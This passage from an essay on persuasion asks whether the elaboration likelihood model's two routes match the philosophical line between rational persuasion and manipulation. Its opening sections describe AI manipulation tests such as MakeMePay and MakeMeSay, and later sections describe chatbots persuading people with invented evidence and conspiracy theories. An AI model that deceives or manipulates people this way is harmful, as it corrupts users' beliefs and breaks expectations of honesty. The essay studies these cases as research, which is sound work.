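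Dementaviciute and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying each test's task instead of the messages a model writes. They ran nine published tests on fifteen models. In seven of the tests, another language model plays the person the model tries to persuade. In one test of rational persuasion, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat. The manipulation tests include two that OpenAI developed. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist asking for donations, and in MakeMeSay, it tries to get its partner to say a secret word without noticing.

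The tests mostly gave different rankings of how persuasive the models were. Across the eight tests with stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order. Rankings from the five tests of rational persuasion were moderately similar (0.56), while those from the three tests of manipulation were almost unrelated (0.03). With so few tests, this difference could be due to chance, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of groupings they had tried.

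Some of the disagreement came from models that declined to manipulate. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay. In a test that asks for arguments in favour of false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. When it did argue as instructed, it persuaded its partner, another language model, 91 per cent of the time, compared with a median of 63 per cent for all the models. Reporting only its overall score would make it look much less able to mislead than it is. Because the partner was not a person, the score also does not measure whether a person would have weighed the arguments.

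One test is hard to classify even when sorting by task. In it, a model is asked to talk a reluctant partner into a harmless request and is offered fifteen manipulative strategies. Dementaviciute and colleagues count this as rational persuasion, but someone who judged the strategies rather than the request could reasonably call it manipulation.

The fifth claim therefore fails in the form a full match would need. The type of message doesn't reveal the route, because the same sentence can lead one person to weigh evidence and another to trust a name. A weaker version, that some content makes scrutiny more likely, is plausible and testable. Coding messages is still a good way to find out what models write and how their instructions change it, and the coded messages can be used in an experiment on how people read them.

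## What the cases share and whether the routes match the philosophical line

The wording of a message doesn't show how a particular person responded to it. Comparing the nine cases therefore means asking, for each, whether people thought carefully about the content and, separately, whether what influenced them was a good reason for the attitude they ended up with.

| Case | What differed between people | What researchers measured | Careful thought? | Good reasons? |
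| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final-exam experiments | Date of the exam, arguments, source | Attitude to the exam | More when the exam was close | The strong arguments, and to some extent the Commission's name |
| Strong and weak exam arguments | Quality of the evidence, date | Attitude, thoughts | Yes about the exam, hardly any about the evidence | Only in the sound version |
| Answering machine | Importance, source, arguments | Rating, thoughts | Yes when the task was important | Partly, since a source can help to interpret an unclear claim |
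| Head-nodding | Head movement, arguments | Attitude to identity cards | Yes | The strong arguments, but not the nod |
| Follow-ups | Source, stake, delay | Attitude days or weeks later | In some groups | How long an attitude lasted did not show this |
| AI labels | Stated author | Support, belief | Unclear for short texts, likely in conversations | Depends on what the label tells the reader |
| Conspiracy chatbots | Side argued, freedom to invent | Belief in the theory | Probably | Mostly when debunking, often not when promoting |
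| Political chatbots | Instructions, number of claims | Agreement | Unknown | A mixture of true and false claims |
| Sorted AI messages | Mostly the model and its instructions | Content of the messages | Unknown | Unknown |

Careful thought and good reasons often come apart, so there are four combinations:

| | Good reasons | Poor reasons or none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful thought | Students who turned against an exam they might face after hearing weak arguments for it | People who believed a chatbot's invented laboratory reports; students whose good mood gave them favourable thoughts about a pen |
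| Reliance on a cue | A student who defers to a national commission about an exam ten years away | Viewers swayed by which speaker was easier to see; students who agreed more with nine weak arguments than with three |

There is fairly good evidence that careful thought can go wrong. In the pen experiment, the mood influenced people by affecting their thoughts. Nobody measured thinking directly when chatbots promoted conspiracy theories, but belief fell after the correction, which suggests that people had been relying on the evidence they were given.

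It is harder to show that people relied on a cue for good reasons. The Missouri students with nothing at stake may have followed the Carnegie name because a commission's support is some evidence in favor of an exam, but group averages can't show this. In the experiment by Darke and colleagues, a poll persuaded students with nothing at stake whether it covered ten people or a thousand. A poll can be good evidence, but these students didn't take into account how good this one was.

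The two mixed combinations cause different problems for the match. If people can rely sensibly on a cue, the peripheral route doesn't always bypass reason. A person who believes an invented report has used her reason, so the central route and engaged reason still go together. But she has also been manipulated, so manipulation doesn't have to bypass reason.

### One kind of evidence

Kruglanski and Thompson's unimodel holds that all persuasion is if-then reasoning. In their example, Dr Smith, a noted environmental specialist, says that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and should therefore be prohibited. A listener who wants to prohibit anything that thins the ozone layer can reach this conclusion from what Dr Smith says about freon, while one who thinks that experts are right can reach it from Dr Smith's expertise. The ELM would place these listeners on different routes,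 yet both have combined a general rule with a particular fact.

They compare cues and arguments to tablets and caplets of a painkiller. A given caplet may contain more of the drug than a given tablet, but at the same dose the form makes no difference. In persuasion, the "dose" includes how long and complex the information is, when it comes and how relevant it seems. They criticize earlier experiments for pairing long arguments with short cues, based on thirteen influential studies from both two-route traditions. In nine of these, the cue also came first. But by their own count, the cue and the arguments were about equally long in Chaiken's experiment with the likeable administrator, so length alone can't explain her result.

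To test the idea, they gave students at the University of Maryland a one-page résumé of a Mr Whittaker (Simply Psychology wrongly says it was several pages). Half the résumés described him as an expert on university curricula, and the other half said he specialised in physical education for young children. Everyone then read the same letter from him in favour of final-year exams. In a second experiment, they used only students who might face the exam and asked half of them to keep a nine-digit number in mind. The table shows average attitudes on a scale from −4 to 4.

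| Students | Expert | Not an expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam might affect them | 0.22 | −0.95 |
| Exam planned for a distant region | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| Might affect them, no distraction | 0.71 | −0.74 |
| Might affect them, remembering a number | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The source's expertise made a significant difference only to students who had both a reason to read closely and the attention to do it. These students relied on the source after some thought, which was sensible because someone who studies curricula is likely to know more about university exams. The 1986 version of the ELM places even careful thought about a speaker on the peripheral route. By that definition, the Maryland students are better evidence than the Missouri students that people can rely on a cue reasonably.

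The letter had two strong arguments and four fairly weak ones, so it was mixed in quality, like the ambiguous description of the answering machine. The résumé may therefore have influenced how students read the letter as well as giving them a separate reason to agree.

The unimodel counts against the claim that relying on a cue bypasses reason, but it doesn't imply that people who rely on cues reason well. Kruglanski and Thompson use "evidence" to mean information that a person takes to be relevant. They note that a devout reader may give more weight to a religious text than to a flawless secular argument, while someone who distrusts all institutions may prefer even a flawed argument to an expert's word. A voter who thinks that tall people are right about taxes would also be using evidence in this sense. If all persuasion works like this, none of it bypasses reason, and the unimodel doesn't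 distinguish that voter from the reader who trusts the treasury secretary.

### Replies from the ELM's side

In *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) answered fifteen commentaries on their theory, including one by Petty and colleagues. The ELM's defenders can say they never confined sources to the peripheral route. In Petty and Briñol's later account of the model, people who think hard examine everything available as a possible argument, including the source, the setting and their own reactions. On that account, the careful Maryland students were treating Mr Whittaker's expertise as an argument, which the ELM predicts.

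They can also point out that a source does more than supply a premise. Petty and Briñol describe an experiment in which people read either a strong or a weak message about Confrin, a new painkiller. Only afterwards were they told that it came from either a federal agency that researches medical products or a fourteen-year-old who had written it for school. People who were told it came from the agency liked Confrin more than the others did if the message was strong, but less if it was weak. Petty and Briñol explain this by self-validation, in which the agency's name made people surer of their thoughts about the message, including their objections.

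If the agency's name were just one more reason to like Confrin, it should have helped after the weak message too. A defender of the unimodel could answer that if an expert agency can offer only weak arguments, there are probably no better ones, which is a reason to think less of the product. But a related experiment on detergents, which used only strong arguments, supports self-validation more directly. People who learned that the source was credible had no more favourable thoughts than the others, but they were more confident in their thoughts and more persuaded. Petty and Briñol also report that a source affects people's confidence in their thoughts when they learn about it after the message, and biases the thoughts themselves when they learn about it before. Kruglanski and Thompson also say that order matters, but mainly because it affects how easily people process information, which doesn't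 obviously explain why the source changes thoughts in one case and confidence in the other.

These replies defend the ELM well as a psychological theory, but they make it harder to defend the match between its two routes and the philosophical line, because an expert's name can be an argument for one reader and a cue for another. "Cue" then describes a way of using information with little thought, and whether that bypasses reason remains an open question.

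### How much a source should count

Collins and colleagues, who include the psychologist Ulrike Hahn and the philosopher Erik Olsson, approach the question from the other side by asking how much a source *should* affect what we believe. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

p(claim | report) = p(report | claim) × p(claim) / p(report)

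Here p(claim | report) is the probability that the claim is true once a source has reported it. In a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers as if by tossing a coin. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a student might think there is a 30 per cent chance that final exams raise test scores, an 80 per cent chance that the Carnegie Commission is reliable, and a 20 per cent chance that a high-school class is.

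If the claim is true, the chance that the Commission will report it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. If the claim is false, the Commission will report it only when it is unreliable and the coin lands the wrong way, so the chance is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. After hearing the Commission's report, the student's confidence should be

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79 per cent.

The same calculation for the high-school class gives about 39 per cent. So a student who becomes much more confident because of the Commission's name may be following the rule correctly. The rule also changes how reliable she should think each source is. Because the claim seemed unlikely to her, the probability she gives to the Commission being reliable should fall from 80 to 71 per cent, and the probability for the class from 20 to 13 per cent.

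It also matters more whether a listener can trust the source when the evidence is better. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the exam works, and the speaker cites figures that are four times as likely to turn up if it does (0.8 against 0.2). She should move to 74 per cent if the Commission cites them but only to 56 per cent if the class does. If the speaker instead tells a story about a friend who took such an exam and got a good job, and the story is equally likely whether or not the exam works, she should stay at 50 per cent whoever tells it.

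In the Missouri study, some of the strong arguments rested on findings from other universities that students couldn't check during the speech. Yet students who might face the exam responded almost equally to the strong speech from either source. The groups were small, and the arguments may have made the class seem more expert, which is partly reasonable in this model. But if these students made no allowance for the source, the ELM's best examples of careful thinkers overlooked a good reason that the less involved students took into account.

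According to Kruglanski and Thompson, Petty offered four possible explanations in 1994 for why cues lose influence when people think hard. People may no longer have the cue in mind when they give their opinion, the arguments may have a much stronger effect, people may react to the cue less strongly because they have thought about it less, or they may consider it and decide that it isn't relevant. They judge the cue as a reason only in the last case. So when a source doesn't sway people who think carefully, we can't conclude that they considered it and judged it irrelevant.

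Collins and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with fictional scenarios in which people had little at stake. Under the ELM, we would expect them to rely mainly on the source, but they considered both source and content, and the effect of each depended on the other, broadly as Bayes' rule requires. Distrust can also be reasonable. In another model, which Olsson developed with Angere, a source can be wrong more often than chance, like a used-car dealer whose praise for one car is a reason to prefer the other. If a source is right only one time in five, its report should lower the first student's confidence from 30 per cent to about 10.

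The Bayesian approach doesn't supply an initial estimate of a source's reliability, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who assumes without grounds that a chatbot is 80 per cent likely to be reliable can follow the rule perfectly and still believe nonsense. The approach also sets a standard without showing that people meet it. A student who always agrees with impressive names might change their view by as much as the rule requires, but then fail to revise it on learning that an exam company had paid for the report.

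### Responding to reasons without noticing

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that people can respond to reasons even when they don't seem to be thinking about any. His argument, which McKenna (2025) discusses in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, concerns nudges, or changes to the setting in which people choose. For example, when an employer enrols new staff in a pension scheme automatically, most stay in it. Critics say this bypasses their reasoning. Levy replies that "Nudges don't simply manipulate us by bypassing our capacities to reason", because the default is also evidence. It works as an implicit recommendation, which gives an employee a reason to stay in if she has grounds to think that her employer isn't exploiting her.

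McKenna compares this to believing what someone tells us, which can be rational even if we never consciously ask whether the speaker is reliable. He thinks Levy is right about some nudges but not all. For example, a picture of a fly in a urinal makes men aim better without giving them any reason to, so it may bypass their critical capacities entirely.

The cues in these experiments divide in the same way. A commission's name or a large poll can work as a recommendation, but a speaker's position on the screen, a pleasant mood and a nod can't. Still, people can be influenced by something that is evidence without responding to it as evidence. One test is whether the influence changes when the evidence gets worse, for example whether the employee would think again if she learned that her employer earned a fee for each person in the scheme. In Darke's experiment, the students whom the exams would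 affect passed a test of this kind by taking account of the size of the poll, while those with nothing at stake failed it. Levy's argument therefore shows that relying on a cue can be a response to reasons, but not that it is one whenever the cue is informative.

McKenna also discusses the ELM directly, and warns that a message full of arguments may persuade someone because it fits her political values, or because those values make the arguments look better than they are. Conversely, a technique that isn't an argument can help people reason. McKenna thinks that presenting climate change to conservatives as a business opportunity may remove an obstacle that had kept them from considering the scientific evidence. If they then change their minds because of the evidence, the change is rational. He grants that people who deliberate consciously may still gain something extra, such as a better understanding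 of the issue.

### Where the two ideas do coincide

The arguments so far all depend on the cue being some sort of evidence, or at least on the person taking it to be. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo discuss experiments in which it was neither. Some researchers paired nonsense syllables with pleasant or unpleasant words. As with the polygons that people saw too briefly to notice, there were no arguments to think about and no stated position to judge. If someone comes to like a syllable in this way, no rule she believes in connects the pleasant words with its merits, and the pairing recommends nothing to her. These are the best examples of persuasion that is peripheral in the ELM's sense and also bypasses reason. (A defender of the unimodel could say that she treats her pleasant feeling as evidence, but she never had the chance to ask where it came from.)

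Deliberate distraction fits both ideas nearly as well. The Maryland experiment shows that it can help a poor source as well as a poor argument. Students who read the physical-education specialist's résumé with full attention opposed the exam, while those who were also remembering a number supported it. A speaker with no relevant qualifications could therefore benefit from distracting the audience. The fit isn't perfect, because distraction can disrupt reasoning without making anyone follow a cue.

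### Narrowing the match

A defender could narrow the claim that the routes match the philosophical distinction in every case. They could count only relatively objective elaboration, in the ELM's sense, as engaging reason. Or they could say that the peripheral route bypasses reason only when the cue is uninformative. The table shows how each option handles the difficult cases.

| Case | Only objective thinking engages reason | Only uninformative cues bypass reason |
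| --- | --- | --- |
| Good mood and the pen | Handles it, since the thinking was biased | Misses it, since the mood worked through careful thought |
| Nodding | Misses it | Misses it |
| Invented evidence | Counts it as engaging reason | Doesn't apply |
| Expert's résumé | Doesn't settle it | Handles it, since expertise is informative |
| A more visible speaker | Doesn't settle it | Handles it |
| A chatbot's many claims | Depends on how people processed them | Depends on who has to know that the number is uninformative |

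Restricting the central route to objective thinking works well for moods and for the students who found fault only with the death-penalty study they disliked. It fails for nodding, because the nodding students responded more to the strength of the arguments. They would look especially objective by the usual test, even though an irrelevant movement was affecting their attitudes. Someone can also think as objectively as possible about a chatbot's invented evidence and still end up with a false belief.

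Restricting the peripheral route to uninformative cues rightly excludes national commissions and relevant experts. But it matters who has to know that the cue is uninformative. If only the researchers know that the number of claims a chatbot makes is no evidence, the user's reason is misinformed rather than bypassed. The restriction works better if the user herself has to know. If she is sure that a speaker's position on the screen has no bearing on who is right, but is swayed by it anyway, the influence has clearly bypassed her judgement. Few experiments have asked people whether they regard the cue as a reason, though, so we don't know how often this happens.

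A defender can combine the two restrictions, so that objective thinking engages reason, and a cue bypasses it if the cue works without any thought and the person herself would dismiss it. This is plausible, but it doesn't cover biased thinking or quick reliance on an informative source, which together make up many of the cases. It also requires judgements about which cues are informative, which the two-route models don't supply. A philosopher who can already make those judgements gains little from also knowing the route.

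### Intention, deception and acceptance

McKenna quotes Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's definition of rational persuasion. A speaker rationally persuades a listener of a claim if he gets her to accept it only by giving her reasons, she accepts it because she recognises some of those reasons, and he intends all of this. Only the second condition concerns what happens in her mind, so knowing which route the persuasion took can tell us about that condition at most.

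A speaker's intention can make a moral difference even when nothing differs in the listener's mind. Noise from roadworks may distract an audience as much as noise the speaker has arranged, but the speaker takes advantage of the audience only in the second case. The same is true of deception. McKenna describes a historian who claims to set out the facts plainly but picks only those that flatter his subject. His readers may think hard about every fact he presents and still have no way of knowing what he left out.

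Even honest arguments can wrong someone. McKenna uses the philosopher George Tsai's example of a father, Peter, who bombards his daughter Claire with reasons to go to law school instead of studying philosophy. The reasons may be good, and Claire may weigh them carefully and be right to accept them. But because he is her father and speaks up while she is still deciding, he puts pressure on her and leaves her less room to work out what she wants for herself. This happens on the central route and doesn't bypass her reason. A chatbot doesn't have a parent's authority, but one that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes may leave its user similarly little room.

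It may help to ask whether the person would accept the process if she learned about it. The reader who trusted the treasury secretary could say, "I went by her position, and I'd do it again." An employee who learns why her employer enrols everyone in the pension scheme may well be content with it. The student with the pen would probably be unhappy to learn that a television programme had influenced her choice, and the nodding students would hardly accept their nodding as a reason. This test sorts the cases better than the routes do, because it separates sensible trust in a source from the influence of a mood, whether or not the person was thinking hard.

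But people may approve of a process because they like the result. The chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories got better ratings than the one that debunked them. If researchers had described the conversation in general terms to the people it misled, before correcting the false claims, many might have approved of it. Their answer would mean little unless they were told that the evidence was invented. It would be safer to ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept, while their attitudes are still unchanged.
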